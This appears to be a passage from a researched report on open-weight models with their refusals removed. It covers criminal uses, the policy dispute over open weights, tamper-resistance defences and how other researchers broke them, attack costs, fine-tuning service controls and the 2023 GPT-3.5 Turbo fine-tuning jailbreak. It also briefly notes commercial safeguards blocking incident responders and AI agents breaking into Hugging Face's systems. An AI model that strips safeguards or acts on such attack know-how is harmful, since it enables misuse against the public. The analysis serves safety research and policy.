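The makers of altered models include hobbyists, people who object to refusals on principle, and businesses. Weidmann told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares AI to a search engine and is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites remove abliterated models. Venice.ai, which sells access to models, commissioned a well-known maker of altered models to modify a Mistral model, and reported that the modified version refused 2.2% of requests. According to 10a Labs,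 volunteers then published 73 repackaged versions, which now circulate through the same channels as the commercial product.

Evidence about criminal services shows more about what sellers offer than about what their customers do. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub applications that use, recommend or default to altered models, and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These included tools for hacking, fraud and generating malware, as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In an earlier and smaller search, Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and documentation of 229 applications, of which they classed 14, about 6%, as malicious. Eleven of these offered explicit or offensive role-play, including one that imitates Hitler, and three produced similar stories. Real growth may explain part of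 the difference, but the two groups also used different criteria for what counts as malicious. Few of the applications seem to have a large following. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (roughly, bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each.

Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites running on unrestricted open models. Thirty-seven offered explicit or offensive role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users and had renamed its two altered models, apparently to hide where they came from. About half of the sites used models whose licences forbid commercial use, so licence terms don't seem to deter these operators. 71% of the sites also offered aligned or closed models, which suggests that the operators don't rely only on altered weights.

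Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned unrestricted open models. Twenty advertised applications, including versions of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Its sellers said it ran on GPT-J-6B, a 2021 base model with no refusal training, so using that model involves no tampering. In the other listings, experienced users taught newcomers to build substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. NPR reports a similar exchange, in which a forum user who wanted to make scam calls with AI was pointed to Heretic. Neither source connects a particular altered model to a particular victim.

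### Abuse imagery, terrorism and states

Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An abuse image is harmful and illegal as soon as it exists, whereas someone who gets malware instructions from a chatbot still has to build the malware and find a target. This is the best-established case of altered open models causing harm, although it involves image models, and the measurements of refusals described so far all concern text. Some of the text services are implicated too. The role-play service with 14,000 users has had to remove prompts that sexualise children, and Lin and colleagues describe prompt writers rewording them to avoid removal.

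Evidence on terrorism is anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to over 70 deaths, in which people used AI for operational help. That tally covers at least 11 AI tools of all kinds and doesn't show how often, if ever, the attackers used altered weights.

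None of these searches was designed to find state or military users, who have little reason to publish what they build. One public example is ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, fine-tuned from Meta's Llama and described in 2024. They aimed to add military knowledge, and any removal of refusals was incidental. A state with its own AI industry can also train its own models instead of using other people's releases. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. Open releases probably matter more to governments and armed groups that can't train a strong model themselves.

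### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an altered open model adds depends on how good open models are. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. On December 3, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A US government evaluation was less favourable, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in April tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

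The gap is wider for hacking. According to Import AI (2026), AISI found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

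Open models are still very capable despite being some months behind. In an October test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Some open models also need no alteration for this kind of work, because they seldom refuse it. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US systems. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

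The strongest releases require hardware that most individuals lack. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, and few individuals could afford to rent the chips to run it for long. Most altered models are much smaller. 10a Labs found that 41% of them have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or gaming computer. Home users are therefore further behind than the headline figures imply, though the difference varies. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best AI systems within a year or less.

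A hosted service removes this limit for its customers. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its altered models, and the customer needs only a web browser. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that someone could run an altered version of a frontier-scale model in a permissive country and sell access to anyone. The operator of such a service could restore some of the control that the developer gave up by checking accounts and cutting customers off, but whether it did so would depend on its motives and local law.

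### The dispute over open weights

The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these concerns into a political dispute. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to prohibit open weights. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, and Hugging Face, Ollama and Venice, which distribute altered models.

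The signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that a ban would still be the wrong response. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models, and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the risk.

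Three days later Nvidia and more than 100 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. In its announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The announcement's main example is Hugging Face, whose systems AI agents broke into in July. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face explained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It then used an open model, GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

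This is good evidence that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that removing refusals helps them, since neither Nvidia nor Willison mentions any alteration to GLM-5.2. Other work does require a model that won't refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help catch bad actors and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Closed providers could meet part of this need by relaxing safeguards for vetted customers, but a hospital or police force may not want to send sensitive files to an outside company.

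Amodei did not sign the letter. In his reply for Anthropic, he opposed banning US businesses from using Chinese open models, partly because a ban would not affect criminals. He also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine programme takes years even in the best case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar concern about computer security from a critic named Papadatos, who says that hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

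The case for openness is therefore strongest where defenders can respond quickly, as Hugging Face did, and weakest where a response takes years, which is also where the irreversibility of a release matters most. A developer who holds back a model can release it later if the danger turns out to be small, but can't recall a model released too early. While the developer waits, though, defenders and researchers go without the model.

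US policymakers debated a ban but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excludes open ones. As of July, the Combating Terrorism Center knew of no major open release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards.

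## Safeguards trained into released weights, and which attackers they stop

Once a developer has released a model's weights, only protections inside the weights can slow an attacker. Researchers have mainly tried two approaches. One is to train the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore what the developer suppressed. The other is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering the data has held up better in tests, but an attacker with suitable documents can undo either protection for little money.

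### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary alignment training makes a model behave well when it is released, but doesn't account for how it will behave after someone trains it further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that aims to control both. TAR repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights so that each attack achieves less.

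TAR starts from a model in which the developer has already suppressed some hazardous knowledge by other means. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how much of the knowledge has come back, works out which change to the weights would have kept it suppressed, and applies that change to the original. The main experiments ran for 750 rounds. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

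λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over different attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge. L_retain is low if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims. The problem has two levels because the defender chooses θ anticipating that the simulated attacker will then train the model from θ toward a different goal.

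Tracing exactly how 64 steps of training depend on the starting weights may be infeasible for a large model. TAR therefore treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights and corrects the original model the way it would correct the attacked copy. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an L_TR that simply trained the model to make the attacker's task go badly, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. They got better results with an L_TR that trained the attacked copy to make its predictions on hazardous text as evenly spread as possible, which disrupted the whole simulated attack.

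Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. They tested their defence, TAR, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while models with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. A version designed to protect refusals was much less effective, with harmful requests succeeding 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

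### What happened when other researchers attacked these defences

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps; the current one claims hundreds. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model. They used the original code and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more reliably.

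RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful requests, failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues tried three training speeds, and at two of them the most effective of five attacks left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

The original TAR results were averages, and in the biology tests 20 of 28 attacks were variants of one method on one dataset. Averages are a poor guide because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep only the best result. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a defence can withstand, as safe makers do. For example, a safe rated TL-15 should resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

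They also found that TAR had hidden the hazardous knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary biology text, which should not have contained the suppressed material, restored most of its accuracy on the weapons-related questions. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. TAR seems to have worked largely by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, which ordinary training practice can often overcome.

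This gap between claims and results is common in the field. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports attacks that weakened both TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, without any fine-tuning, although TAR held up better.

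TamperBench, the set of attacks described earlier, gives the widest comparison. On the published TAR model, the most effective attack reached a harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, TAR had sharply reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from about 45% to about 18%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failures to follow the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

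Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two post-trained models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to 7–9%, and attackers could still make those models comply. TAR lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

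Some of these defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They tuned the settings of Booster, which trains a model to be less sensitive to harmful examples, against this attack and then searched for new versions of the attack that might beat it. The harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. When the attacker could use the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

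The weaker attack resembles accidental tampering, or tampering by a customer who has to hide harmful examples from a fine-tuning service. But someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps or dilute their data.

A newer method, PATCHER, simulates much longer attacks. To save computation, it calculates how an attack shifts the weights and reuses that shift for many rounds of defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduced PATCHER, reports that after full fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, a PATCHER model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 56% for a model with plain safety training and 91% for one with TAR. But with a different attack dataset, PATCHER's rate was 71%, only slightly better than the 76% for plain safety training. These results come from the method's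 own developers, who tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given the history of TAR, it seems wise to wait for independent results.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

If suppression mostly hides a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer might do better to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data stripped of text related to biological threats.

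The filter works in two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". If it finds at least two, it passes the document to a small AI model that judges whether the subject is really dangerous. More than 90% of documents never reached the second stage, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

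The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions presented so that they couldn't compare the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. TAR had failed that kind of test, so this is good evidence that filtering does not work by hiding knowledge.

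The attacker in this experiment is stronger than TAR's, with the weights, enough computing power for 10,000 training steps and a ready-made collection of 24,453 relevant documents. But the models were small, had no chat training and had learned from far less text than commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues tested them with multiple-choice questions, which measure factual knowledge better than the ability to help with an experiment. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, so a developer can't assume that a given filter will work.

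Filtering also does little to stop an attacker who wants to remove refusals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise scientific knowledge, which is found only in a small part of its training data, but does not prevent general tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests.

Later studies by other groups make filtering look easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model could predict the wording of other medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is roughly one three-thousandth of the text used in O'Brien's attack. The two numbers measure different things, though,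 and a model can probably learn to predict the vocabulary of medical papers well before it can answer an expert's questions.

At every fiftieth step of pre-training, Glarou and Jaggi then adjusted the weights to make some of the removed medical text less likely. This raised the fine-tuning needed from about 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, a 20-fold increase. It had little effect on general ability and a moderate effect on biology, the nearest subject. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. If the advantage continues to grow with size, suppression during pre-training could become useful for large models, but they tested only models of up to a billion parameters.

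Filtering is already common in models of biological sequences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the models' training data. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its predictions for other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, but a student could easily afford it even for the largest model.

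### Steps, hours and dollars

Researchers usually report tamper resistance as a number of training steps, but the cost of a step depends on the size of the model and how much text the step processes. In O'Brien's attack, each step covered about 30,000 tokens, so 500 steps would cover about 15 million. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens would take half an hour on an H100 and cost less than $2, using the earlier arithmetic and prices.

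The table converts the other results in the same way, except for the protein model, whose time and cost come from Maiwald and colleagues. They also estimated that one run of O'Brien's attack would cost about $50, using a higher price for a faster chip.

| Safeguard | Model size | Fine-tuning in the attack | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training defence that lasts 500 steps | 8 billion parameters | About 15 million tokens | Half an hour | Under $2 |
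| Filtering of text on biological threats | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | About 9 hours | $24 to $50 |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | Enough to restore the lost ability | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 |
| Filtering of medical text, plus suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Half a minute | A few cents |

An attacker who needed 40 attempts at O'Brien's attack would spend $1,000 to $2,000. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a LoRA run on 305 million tokens would cost about $9,400, nine times the earlier estimate for 34 million tokens. This estimate assumes a larger model needs no more text to relearn the subject, but the protein results suggest it might need more. Even so, the cost is small compared with the monthly cost of running such a model.

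The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Before the first step, the attacker needs a suitable machine, working code, some skill and a dataset. After that, each step of O'Brien's attack costs about half a cent or less. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power and expertise to run more. Casper and colleagues question whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter, since even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

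### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would succeed in altering the weights, and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this approach malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cyber security, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. In both cases they wanted the most capable model they could produce, not just one that would comply.

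The altered gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in either domain. Wallace and colleagues judged that it might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

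Few outside attackers could match the staff and training tools that OpenAI used, so the tests were a demanding check on what attackers could do with the model in 2025. They don't show the most that attackers could do with it later, when training methods and the software around models have improved. The tests also covered only biology and cybersecurity, and they measured scores on set tasks, not whether a person with the model could complete an attack.

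Comparing a model with other open models is a sensible way to measure the added risk of one release, but if every developer relies on this comparison, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

Other developers don't seem to have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model they knew of whose developer had published fine-tuning attacks carried out before release. The Combating Terrorism Center said it knew of no such tests as of July 2026, which overlooks gpt-oss but also suggests that other developers had not done the same. Neither source covers later releases. The hacking scores reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro compare the model's skill with and without certain training data, which is useful but doesn't measure how easily an attacker could restore what is missing.

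### Data, expertise and documents

Defenders are unlikely to be able to protect refusals. A defence like TAR might stop a hobbyist who runs a public tool once and gives up when it fails, but not a skilled uploader who can make dozens of attempts and then share the modified model with the hobbyist.

O'Brien and colleagues believe that getting good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers estimate that an attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to get good data. That would be hundreds of times the cost of the computing.

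This may overstate the difficulty in some fields and understate it in others. Part of the $200,000 went to test questions, and an attacker could manage with fewer. Much of the text in O'Brien's attack came from scientific papers, which a trained biologist would know how to find. The missing data can be even easier to obtain for protein models, since Maiwald and colleagues took their viral sequences from a standard research database. But WMDP excludes the most dangerous information by design, and a collection that included it would be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of a barrier data will be.

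An attacker who has documents containing the dangerous information may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien's filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this in models the attacker had not fine-tuned, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents. Any model that can search the web could find some of these passages.

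O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, the model adds little, because the attacker could have searched for it himself. This is true of a single fact, but less clearly true of a long project, in which someone has to decide what to look for, combine many papers and notice when one of them is wrong. Human experts do this better than novices, and a model trained on the subject may likewise do it better than one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If models without that training do the work badly, filtering would keep much of its value even when the papers are public.

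A lack of expertise therefore probably limits attackers more than a lack of computing power, and in many cases more than a lack of data. A state laboratory or an experienced biologist can choose the right papers, use them to fine-tune a filtered model or include them in the prompt, and judge whether the answers make sense. Novices can't reliably do any of this, and they would have gained the most from an unfiltered model. Filtering is most likely to stop them, provided that nobody publishes a version with the knowledge restored and that they can't get the same help from another developer's unfiltered model.

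## Fine-tuning services: changing weights the customer never holds

Fine-tuning services let customers change how a closed model behaves without holding its weights, so the provider keeps the control that a developer gives up by releasing a model. This control matters because a small amount of training can break a model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers broke those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. By December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had closed much of their fine-tuning to new customers, though Google still offered to tune a recent closed model.

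### From account to monitored use

To fine-tune a model on Microsoft's Foundry platform, a customer needs a subscription to Azure, the company's cloud service. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that an ordinary user in the customer's organisation may train a model, but only someone with owner rights may deploy it, meaning put it into service. An employee who wanted to misuse an employer's account would need those rights, or help from someone who had them. Casper and colleagues list identity checks on customers among the tools available to developers of closed models. Such checks deter people who fear being traced, but would do less against a criminal with a stolen account or an intelligence agency with a front company.

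The customer then uploads prompts paired with the answers the model should learn. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends 100 to 500. Someone who trains an open model on their own hardware can keep this data private, but a service customer has to give it to the provider. Having to share the data is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants to add dangerous knowledge, and so has to upload it, than for one who only wants to weaken refusals.

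Before training starts, Microsoft scans the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If it finds content above set severity limits, which customers can't adjust, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way, so cost doesn't deter attackers at this step.

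The provider runs the training, usually in minutes or hours. The customer can choose only a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Controlling the training gives the provider defences that the developer of an open release lacks. The provider can mix safety examples into the customer's data or remove problematic ones, two methods mentioned in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025). It can also repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that both kinds of defence assume central control over fine-tuning.

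When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on committing illicit acts. If the model falls below the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the model and checks them for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the training data.

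A model that passes runs on the provider's machines. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting, even if nobody uses the model, and removes any deployment that has been idle for more than 15 days, although the customer can deploy the model again. A model tuned at OpenAI stops working when the company retires its base model, even if an attacker has spent months on it.

The provider can also monitor what people ask. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. A customer whose application serves many people can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI may currently restrict or block people for suspicious activity in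 biology or chemistry. That document covers GPT-5, while OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 models. However, OpenAI also says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

The threat of losing access to OpenAI's services best deters established companies whose products depend on them, but these customers have the least reason to tamper with a model. Someone who opened an account under a false name loses little if banned.

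### Who can tune a closed model in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to its retirement schedule, it has refused training jobs since May 7, 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. An attacker would now have to control an account that is already active. The schedule gives no security reason for the closure, but the restriction is stricter than most identity checks.

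Microsoft sells many of the same models and supports them for longer. Hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by February, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. Under Microsoft's schedule as of June, new customers could train these models only until the base models retired in October. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* describes a separate service, Frontier Tuning, for Microsoft's own MAI models.

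Amazon offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its AI platform. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), which announced that all customers could fine-tune the model, called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. In June 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, but the entry was out of date. Amazon takes no new training jobs for models it has marked as "legacy", and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku reached that stage in March. The Llama models on the fine-tuning list had all reached it by the end of September, so mainly Amazon's own Nova models remain open to new jobs.

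| Provider | Closed models | Who can start a new job in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027; tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working on January 14 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models | Existing customers, until at least April 2027; tuned versions run until October 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Customers in a private preview, as of May |
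| Amazon | Nova models | Bedrock customers |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Nobody; Amazon withdrew the model in September |
| Google | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers, as of July |

Most of these models are old, except Gemini 3.5 Flash and whatever providers offer privately to selected customers. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI now directs its users to GPT-6 models. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, an attacker who wants a capable model would generally do better to download a recent open one than to tune GPT-4.1 under supervision. If a leading developer opened its newest model to fine-tuning again, fine-tuning services would immediately become more attractive to attackers.

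### Renting training for open models

Other companies rent out the infrastructure for training open models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched one such service, Tinker, in 2025. Customers write their own training program and call four functions, which generate text, calculate the adjustments to the weights, apply them and save the result, while the company manages the chips. The models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters and come from families that include Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Together AI, a competitor, advertises turning open models into "custom models you own" in *Together Post-Training*. The large cloud companies also offer training for open models. Microsoft listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among its tunable models in May, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*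 covers several versions of Google's Gemma 4.

Services that fine-tune open-weight models look much like closed-model services to customers, but they give the provider far less control. If the customer can download the tuned model, the provider can't monitor or delete that copy, and the customer is in the same position as anyone else who has altered an open release. Even without a download, he could repeat the training elsewhere, because the original weights are public and he has the training examples. Rejecting a harmful job therefore delays the attacker and sends him to another supplier or to rented chips.

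Rented training makes tampering easier. Much of the difficulty of training the largest open models is getting them to run across many machines, and Tinker's staff have already solved that for models of up to a trillion parameters. An attacker who can write a short training program no longer needs to know how to manage a cluster, but he has to let a company process his training data. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their content and that the company never trains on it. That promise would not by itself stop the company from checking the content for abuse.

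### The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments of 2023

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. Within weeks, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM had used the public service to train the model on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers (*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They then gave the tuned model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade its replies.

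GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to about 2% of the instructions before training and about 89% after training on ten examples. In a policy brief on the work, Stanford HAI (2024) puts the cost at less than $0.20 and says that the tuned models complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech.

Microsoft tells its customers that ten examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. That is reasonable advice for teaching a model a new task, such as sorting insurance claims, but weakening refusals takes far less data because the model already has the abilities needed to comply.

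By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were testing tuned models before release, and Microsoft was also screening the data. Neither company's guide cites the 2023 experiments as the reason for these checks. Such checks are best suited to catching the simplest form of the attack, which uses a handful of openly harmful examples. The data may fail the screening, and a model that complies with almost every request should fail a test in several categories.

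The experiments remain relevant even though GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, because they showed that customers can change a model's behaviour without possessing its weights. Before them, a developer might have assumed that keeping the weights on its own servers also kept the safeguards intact.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Although nobody had designed this data to weaken refusals, the share of harmful instructions that received answers graded as most harmful rose from about 5% to about a third. Stanford HAI warns in its brief that customers may therefore compromise a model's safety just by customising it. The harmless-text attacks in TamperBench had a similar effect on open models.

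A likely reason is that such collections consist almost entirely of examples of compliance. Each example makes the model slightly more likely to answer a request directly, and few give it practice in refusing. The customer sees that the model has improved at the intended job and has no particular reason to test it with questions about explosives.

This kind of damage matters because customers often make their tuned models available to other people. Suppose a retailer trains a model on its customer-service records, unintentionally weakening its refusals, and puts it on a public website. The shoppers who use it don't know that it differs from the model the provider tested, and a few of them may discover that it now answers questions it used to refuse.

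Testing the fine-tuned model is a good defence against accidents, since an honest customer isn't hiding anything and will usually want to fix the problem. Such a customer can use OpenAI's message about failed categories to decide what to add to the training data. But the tests are less consistent than a simple pass or fail suggests.

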